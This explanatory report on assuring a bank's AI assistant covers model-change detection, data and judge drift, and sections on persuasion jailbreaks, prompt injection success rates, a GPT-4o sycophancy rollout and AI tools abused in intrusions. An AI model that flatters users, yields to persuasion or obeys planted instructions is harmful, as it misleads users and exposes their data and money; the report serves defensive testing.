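Frequent testing creates false alarms even when each test is very accurate. Hourly checks on 189 endpoints make 189 × 24 = 4,536 tests a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would raise about 4.5 false alarms a day. The 37 suspected changes average only about 0.45 a day across all the endpoints. If all 37 were real and there were no others, roughly ten in every eleven alarms would be false.

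Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule for the real endpoints than for the laboratory tests. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The bank's S of 0.25 would not have qualified. This rule removes most false alarms, but it also discards small shifts, so the field study could have missed changes that the method can detect in a laboratory. The bank, by contrast, has only one endpoint to watch. At the 0.1% rate, it would get a false alarm about every six weeks and could probably investigate each one.

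A genuine alarm shows that something changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The cause could be new hardware, compressed weights or further training, but not a change in customers' questions, because the test prompt stays the same. On one of the 189 endpoints, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the host converted numbers into text. In Gao and colleagues' study, the statistical distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their coding accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, similarly concludes that current methods across the field are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they matter.

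The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that a model hasn't changed. If a provider relaxes a filter that blocks questions about explosives, the model's reply to "x" will probably stay the same, even though the change could matter far more than new hardware. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined unofficial resellers of model access, warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify that a seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest provider might also recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that earlier research had concluded that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

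Change detection is therefore most useful for deciding when to run more expensive tests. After an alarm, the bank could ask the model its 500 fee questions again and compare the answers with its saved answers from the original test. It needs the saved answers because the old system may no longer exist. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a fair comparison requires searching for new attacks on both versions.

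### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o without changing the model's name, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of good answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

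OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately might not have revealed this effect.

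OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the automated evaluations, including those of its behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. That result was misleading, because people may well give good ratings to a model that flatters them. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas this problem involved users who had done nothing wrong.

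OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

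By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt. An assurer who tested ChatGPT on Saturday and again on Wednesday would have tested two different systems. Any of the statistical methods above might have detected the switch if it had also reached an API, but none would have shown that the new model was sycophantic.

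OpenAI did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it acknowledged that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when other results look good.

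More than a year later, Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven providers, including OpenAI, that run both a chatbot and an API. None disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

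## Drift in data and in use

A bank's test results can go out of date even if the provider leaves the model unchanged for a year, because customers may ask different questions or the right answers may change. Both changes are forms of data drift, although some papers, including *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), use that term only for changes in the inputs.

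### Three kinds of drift

Let x be a customer's request and y the right response to it. The probability of a particular pair splits into two parts, in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x) = P(x|y) × P(y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right response to request x. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts drift by which part changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the assistant correctly answers 99.5% of questions about overdraft fees, 96% about foreign-payment fees and 92% about mortgage fees. If these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of requests, its overall accuracy is 98.05%. A mortgage campaign in the holiday season changes the mix to 50%, 30% and 20%, and accuracy drops to 96.95%. The assistant answers each kind of question as well as it did before, but it no longer meets the bank's 98% standard.

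Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. In a wave of card fraud, more customers need a card freeze, but victims word their messages as they always have. Normally, most people who write "I don't recognise this payment" have forgotten a purchase. During the wave, more of them are fraud victims, so an assistant that assumes a forgotten purchase will be wrong more often.

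Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. If a bank drops its charge for payments in euros, customers may keep asking what a transfer to Spain costs, but last month's answer is now wrong.

### New requests, old knowledge and edited documents

A credit scorecard, the model a bank uses to estimate whether a borrower will default, accepts only the fields its designers chose, but customers can type anything into a bank's chat assistant. They can start asking it whether to combine their debts or how to word a letter to a landlord, and the foundation model behind it will often produce a fluent answer, even though the bank never assessed either use. The bank may not know about these uses unless somebody reads the conversations.

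In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how real requests vary, using a public collection of about a million requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three small open models on requests from one period, user group or region, then tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a copy fine-tuned on data that matched the test, and picked the better reply. The similarity score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

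| Difference between training and test requests | Similarity | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average of the three loss rates, not a 73% fall in quality. In the comparison over time, the outdated model lost only slightly more often than it won, perhaps partly because its opponent had also trained on the earlier months. Requests differed less between user groups than between periods, yet the losses across user groups were far larger. The size of a change in requests is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The deployment was simulated and used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A large hosted model would probably handle unfamiliar requests better.

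A foundation model's own knowledge is not updated after training ends. If the government later changes the limit on tax-free savings, the model may keep giving the old figure unless the bank supplies the new one, for example through retrieval. With retrieval, the assistant's answers depend on documents that staff edit, so an edit can change its behaviour without any change to its code.

A model may answer questions incorrectly even when given a correct document. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on six question-answering benchmarks, using passages that people had edited since the models' training data was collected. The models answered less accurately as the passages diverged in meaning from the versions in that data, while human readers' accuracy stayed fairly stable.

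### Measuring a change in requests

Banks already monitor their scorecards for changes in the mix of borrowers, most often with the population stability index. The bank could apply it to the assistant's requests as follows:

1. Choose a reference period, ideally the one the test questions came from. Sort its requests into categories, and call each category's share q.
2. Sort a recent sample by the same rules, and call each category's share p. If a language model does the sorting, its version has to stay fixed, or a change in the sorter could look like a change in the customers.
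3. Calculate (p − q) × ln(p/q) for each category and add up the results.

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

The two factors always have the same sign, so a category adds to the index whether it grows or shrinks.

| Category | Reference share q | Recent share p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft fees | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Foreign-payment fees | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
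| Mortgage fees | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | about 0.18 |

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 prompts an investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a material change that may require rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis and calls them arbitrary. *Statistical properties of the population stability index* (Yurdakul and Naranjo) points out that banks use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes.

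Sample size strongly affects the index. Potgieter and colleagues simulated ten equally common categories with no real change. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of simulations with 50 observations, but almost never with 200. When they simulated a real shift with a true value of 0.1, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500, because larger samples give values closer to the true one.

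A test of statistical significance would avoid the false alarms, but with a lot of data it flags changes too small to matter. With three categories and 20,000 requests, a value above about 0.0003 is significant at the 5% level. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows that a significance test on 100,000 customers would reject stability if the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5%. Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how far any category may move, such as 5 percentage points, and testing whether the change exceeds that limit.

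Neither approach measures harm. The bank's 0.18 falls in the "investigate" band, and in the example above the same shift took accuracy below the required standard. If the assistant had answered all three kinds of question equally well, the shift would not have changed its accuracy.

The index also works badly for new kinds of request. If a category was empty in the reference period, q is zero and the index becomes infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. The bank can add an "other" category that already contains a few requests, but somebody still has to read the requests that fall into it. A shift within a category, such as more overdraft questions in Spanish, doesn't change the index.

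### When the right answers change

If the bank drops its euro charge and customers keep asking the same questions, the index stays at zero. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that standard tests for comparing two samples can't directly test P(y|x). Its procedure first checks for label shift and, if there is none, compares inputs and outcomes together, which requires knowing the outcomes.

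The bank therefore needs fresh human labels. Each week, staff could draw a random sample of conversations and write the correct answers from the current fee list before reading the assistant's replies. They can't reuse the old answer key, because if both the key and the document store still contain the old euro charge, the assistant's wrong answer will match the key and be scored as correct.

The bank's staff can look up a fee the same day. A lender may wait 12 months to learn which borrowers default, and hospitals often wait days or weeks for a diagnosis or outcome.

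### Four hospital systems after launch

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. They were conventional predictive systems, not chatbots, and each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Their models, input definitions, decision thresholds and intended uses stayed the same, so a model update could not have caused any decline.

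The study measured AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a system estimates a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration slope shows whether the sizes of the risk estimates are right. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the estimates are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope from month 6 | Wait for outcomes |
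|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first six months, AUROC for the deterioration and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have seen little wrong, even though staff were already acting on distorted risk estimates.

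Missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did. They were also visible immediately, before outcomes were known. The bank has similar signals, including failed balance look-ups and searches that return no document.

The study shows associations at a single organisation, so it can't establish that missing data caused the decline. Kopanitsa also notes that a system can affect the outcomes it predicts. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the warning may look like an error.

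Some systems may not decline like this. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but *High Time for Pathology AI*, which discusses their research, cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many deployed pathology tools will degrade.

### Telling data drift from a changed model

If the weekly review starts finding more wrong answers, customers may be asking harder questions, or the provider may have changed the model. Statistical tests on a hosted model's outputs can reveal a change in the model, but they can't show whether that change caused the bank's errors.

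A replay can help separate the two. The bank saves a fixed set of prompts, along with the system prompt and retrieved documents that accompanied each one. It later sends the model exactly the same material, and the same judge scores the new answers by the same rules. In *AI Assurance* (2026), Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the consultancy Thoughtworks recommend running such tests at least daily and after every change to a model or prompt.

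| Replay scores | Live quality | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Falls | The data: new requests, changed answers or edited documents |
| Fall | Falls | The model or how the provider runs it, though the data may have drifted too |
| Fall | Holds | A model change that affects few current requests |

The documents need to be saved because a replay that fetched today's fee schedule could make a bad edit by the bank's staff look like a fault in the model. A second replay can use the live documents and current system prompt. If scores fall only in the second replay, the bank's own changes are the likely cause. Badagi and colleagues also advise testing separately whether the search finds the right documents and whether the answer is faithful to them.

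Replaying saved requests can miss a model change that affects only other requests. Scores vary from run to run, so a lasting decline is better evidence of a change than a low score on one day.

### When the judge changes

The diagnosis fails if the judge changes. When the judge is a hosted language model, its provider can update it too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can change even when the answers don't. Replay scores could therefore fall while the assistant's model stays the same.

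In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models graded 2,377 student essays. All five changes of judge version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

Adjusting a newer judge model's scores by a constant can correct a uniform shift, but it can't restore distinctions that the judge no longer makes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, so newer judges aren't always stricter. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected for the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those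 might not have noticed a problem.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a check that uses anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores the anchors, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. New customers or a worse assistant can't affect this gap, because the anchor answers never change. If the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the live scores do, or soon afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge.

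Li ran the method 60 times on each of two datasets, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every five live items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 on the other. With only 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of the 60 runs on each dataset.

However, the new judge was more lenient and the live monitor detected only falling scores, so the method was unlikely to attribute the change to the assistant by mistake. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With the longest waiting period for the anchor alarm, the method wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and none on the second. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs in which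 nothing had changed.

The bank could avoid silent updates to the judge by running an open model on its own computers, as long as it also kept the scoring prompt and settings unchanged. It would still need people to check that the judge scores well. The human scores can also go out of date. People will have marked an anchor answer correct if it quotes the old euro charge, because that charge applied at the time. A judge that now marks the same answer wrong will appear to have drifted. The bank therefore has to review its anchors whenever its fees or rules change.

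## Social engineering of models through prompts

The bank's customers may change their questions over a year without meaning any harm, but attackers change theirs on purpose. Some of their methods come from social engineering, which is much older than computers and means deceiving people into giving up information or access. A fraudster who phones a call centre may pose as a police officer, invent an emergency or begin by asking for a small favour. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and similar appeals can get them to do things they would otherwise refuse.

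A user can try to persuade a model directly, such as by talking a bank's assistant into discussing another customer's account. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the user is usually the victim. The two attacks need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation. It also reports that, when tested as an agent without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

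### Persuasion by the user

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had described in people. They held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. For each principle, they compared a request that used it with a control request that didn't. The model complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

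A later, bigger study by largely the same team, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested the reasoning models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The team ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

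| Principle | What it relies on | GPT-4o mini, request for an insult | Three newer models, request about a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts and officials | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | Wanting to stay consistent with an earlier step | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise and similarity | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
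| Scarcity | Limited time or supply, including urgency | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | What others are doing | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The average effect shrank from about 39 points to 16, but this doesn't measure how much models improved, because the first study used a smaller model without reasoning and one of its two requests was much milder. In the second study, compliance rose for all 21 pairs of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them, so they could recognise at least some of the attempts.

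The 35.3% isn't a typical compliance rate either, because the researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. Persuasion can change compliance most in these cases. The effect might be much smaller for requests that a model always refuses.

The control requests may matter as much to an assurer as the persuasive ones. Each control resembled its persuasive version in length, tone and context, so the controls differed between principles. Compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion. A tester who words each harmful request in only one way is therefore partly measuring the effect of that wording.

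Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by their results, because the effects depended heavily on how they implemented each one. Results from humans also don't always carry over to models. People agree to a request more often if they have just refused a larger one. In a 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which strategies of this kind were among the weakest against models. Attacks based on commitment, by contrast, had average success rates of 84% to 94%. Susceptibility also varies between versions of one model. Franco found that one-shot persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

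Nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns such as deference to experts from their training text, and that human raters then reinforce these patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers. If so, the weakness comes partly from the same training that makes an assistant pleasant to use.

### Instructions planted by a third party

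OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares prompt injection to phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The attack is possible because a language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks a sentence in an email as text to summarise rather than an instruction to follow.

A model's tools and permissions determine how much damage social engineering can do. A chatbot without tools can only write a bad answer, whereas an agent might forward private messages or make a payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes any agent as exposed if it can read private data and act on the user's behalf. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim. Someone who deceived the bank's assistant now might get it to freeze a customer's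 card. If the bank later lets the assistant make payments, the same deception could empty an account, even if the assistant is no easier to fool.

Early prompt injections were often blunt commands, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. One of its examples, which combined a plausible business pretext with urgency and a claim of authorisation, succeeded half the time, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Prompt Injection Defenses Use Social Engineering Framework* (2026). A message with a good pretext is harder for a filter to block than a blunt command because it looks like the ordinary work emails that the agent is supposed to read.

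The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams on people misleading, and the objection has some merit. An employee who becomes suspicious can phone the supposed sender. Employees also react differently to the same message, whereas copies of one model may well react alike, in which case an attack that works on one will work on most of them.

### Success rates in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models. It built a benchmark from 1,804 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models, and used it to test Claude models in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use (operating a computer through its screen). Anthropic published the results in September. The tests ran with Anthropic's specific defences against prompt injection switched off.

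| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

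The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the model's summer attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed how the test handled blocked requests. The bank could have seen either figure for the same model, depending on when it looked.

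Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. Probes, an added defence, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

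| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

The measured attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 91% because the second test used a stronger attacker. The models' ranking also changed, so the earlier test would have been a poor guide even for choosing between them. Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each attempt increases their risk of detection. These are fair reasons not to treat 91% as a forecast. But the earlier attacker had the same advantages, so 2.68% was not a worst-case estimate.

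When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test, so the figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect the older model. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The filter was meant to prevent misuse by the user, but it had apparently increased the exposure to attacks by third parties. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the fallback to Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference.

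A model can also resist attacks well in one kind of task and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that in February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable in coding than in computer use, where the earlier kind of Shade attack succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts.

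### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes k independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

| Attempts | Rate of 1% per attempt | Rate of 0.1% per attempt |
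|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

If a model becomes one-tenth as likely to give in to each malicious prompt, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps when each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but it helps less when software can send thousands of attempts for almost nothing.

Real attempts aren't independent, and measured rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. It fits Opus 5's results against the earlier Shade even less well. Shade succeeded in only 27 of the 40 scenarios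 within 200 attempts, although a rate of 2.68% per attempt predicts a success in nearly all of them.

The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 10 of 100 scenarios have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other 90 can't be broken. The average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the 10 weak scenarios, so the share broken is about 10%, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate per attempt.

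The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, so p rises as k grows. But a defender who notices the failures and blocks the account ends the attempts early. If a fraudster sends the same email to a thousand customers of a bank whose assistant follows such an instruction 1% of the time, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. Without independence, the actual number could easily be zero or several hundred.

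### Reporting a result that will age

The bank's sample finding stated only that the assistant withstands a listed set of jailbreaks and prompt injections. It should also give the test date and the attacker's budget, for example that an automated attacker that could see the assistant's replies made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in two of them. It should report the share of attempts that succeeded as well as the share of scenarios, because the two can give very different impressions. For Opus 5, only 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but two-thirds of the scenarios had at least one success.

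The date matters even if the bank and its provider change nothing, because attackers' methods will change. New attack methods, as well as new models, should therefore trigger a retest. Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade would have been a good reason to test Opus 5 again. Rerunning the old attacks would have missed the problem, as with Mitra's replays on Gemma.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its systems, according to the company's account in *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (Slashdot, 2026). The attack began with a fake job interview for a software engineer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the hackers as North Korean, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*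 (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also used a tampered developer tool. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) describes how a compromised employee computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools helped make the theft possible. Co-chief executive Richard Teng said Binance had since replenished 98% of the affected assets.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert said Binance's own AI tools had become part of the attack. Fake interviews and tampered software can work against companies that don't use AI, but companies that do use it also risk having an intruder hijack their AI tools.

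An intruder can hijack an AI tool without prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer can make requests as that employee, and a tool that ignores every planted instruction would still carry them out. The theft is therefore weak evidence about how easily hidden text can manipulate models, but much better evidence that intruders can use an internal AI tool in an attack. An assurer who examined only customer-facing products would have missed this tool.

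### Training models and limiting what they can do

Training can make a model harder to deceive without taking away any of its tools. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains language models to attack its browser agent and find injections that unfold over many steps. When these models find a new class of attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve monitoring.

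This protects best against known attacks. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier had written: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have become much better at resisting known attacks since then, but with their probes off, the stronger Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 or more of the 40 coding scenarios against each of the four Claude models.

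A model's next version can also lose gains made in training. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. It acknowledges that Anthropic disclosed this but objects that the disclosure came under a reassuring headline.

The alternative is to assume that someone will eventually deceive the model and to restrict what it can do. If the bank's balance look-up returns only the logged-in customer's balance, no pretext will get another customer's balance out of it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which applies this idea more generally through information-flow control. This tracks where data came from and restricts actions accordingly. The bank could use such a system to block any card freeze prompted by text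 in a payment reference, however convincing the text was.

Such rules can be hard to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent using a website acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule at that level can't easily distinguish a payment from a harmless click. Agents also need to follow some outside text, such as tool documentation, so a rule against following any would stop them working. Asking the user to approve each important action avoids some of these problems, and OpenAI advises users to check such requests carefully. But people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

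Filters fall between the two approaches. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines probes on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Professional red-teamers' attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 browser environments without these safeguards and in none with them. By the rule of three, zero successes in 110 environments is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.7% in similar ones. The attacks also came from tests on the older Opus 4.7.

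The bank should put strict limits first wherever a mistake could move money or expose someone's data. These limits do much less against a user who persuades a model to explain how to make a drug, because the answer itself is the harm and there is no tool to take away. Reducing that risk depends on training and on filters that check the output.

The bank can also test its limits without deceiving the model. It can replace the model with a simple script that requests the worst actions the tools might allow, such as looking up a stranger's balance or freezing a thousand cards, and check that the surrounding software blocks them. The results don't depend on how persuasive an attacker is or which model the bank uses, as long as the tools, permissions and surrounding software stay the same.

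## Weaknesses in providers and their supply chains

A bank that strictly limits its assistant's tools is still exposed to problems at its provider. Customers' questions pass through computers run by the provider or a separate host, so the bank depends on those companies' security and staff, and on the software they buy or download. It also depends on the data used to train the model. The provider may retire the model before the bank has finished testing a successor. Testing the assistant on 500 fee questions doesn't measure any of these risks.

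Some of the risk comes from companies the bank has never dealt with. In November 2025, an attacker used a fraudulent text message to break into Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with analytics, and exposed profile data about some users of OpenAI's API. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own systems weren't affected. Even a flawless security test of those systems would therefore have missed the weakness. An attack on TanStack, which is widely used open-source software, also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers got any customer data.

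### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went in through ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says they found a way in within 12 hours and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

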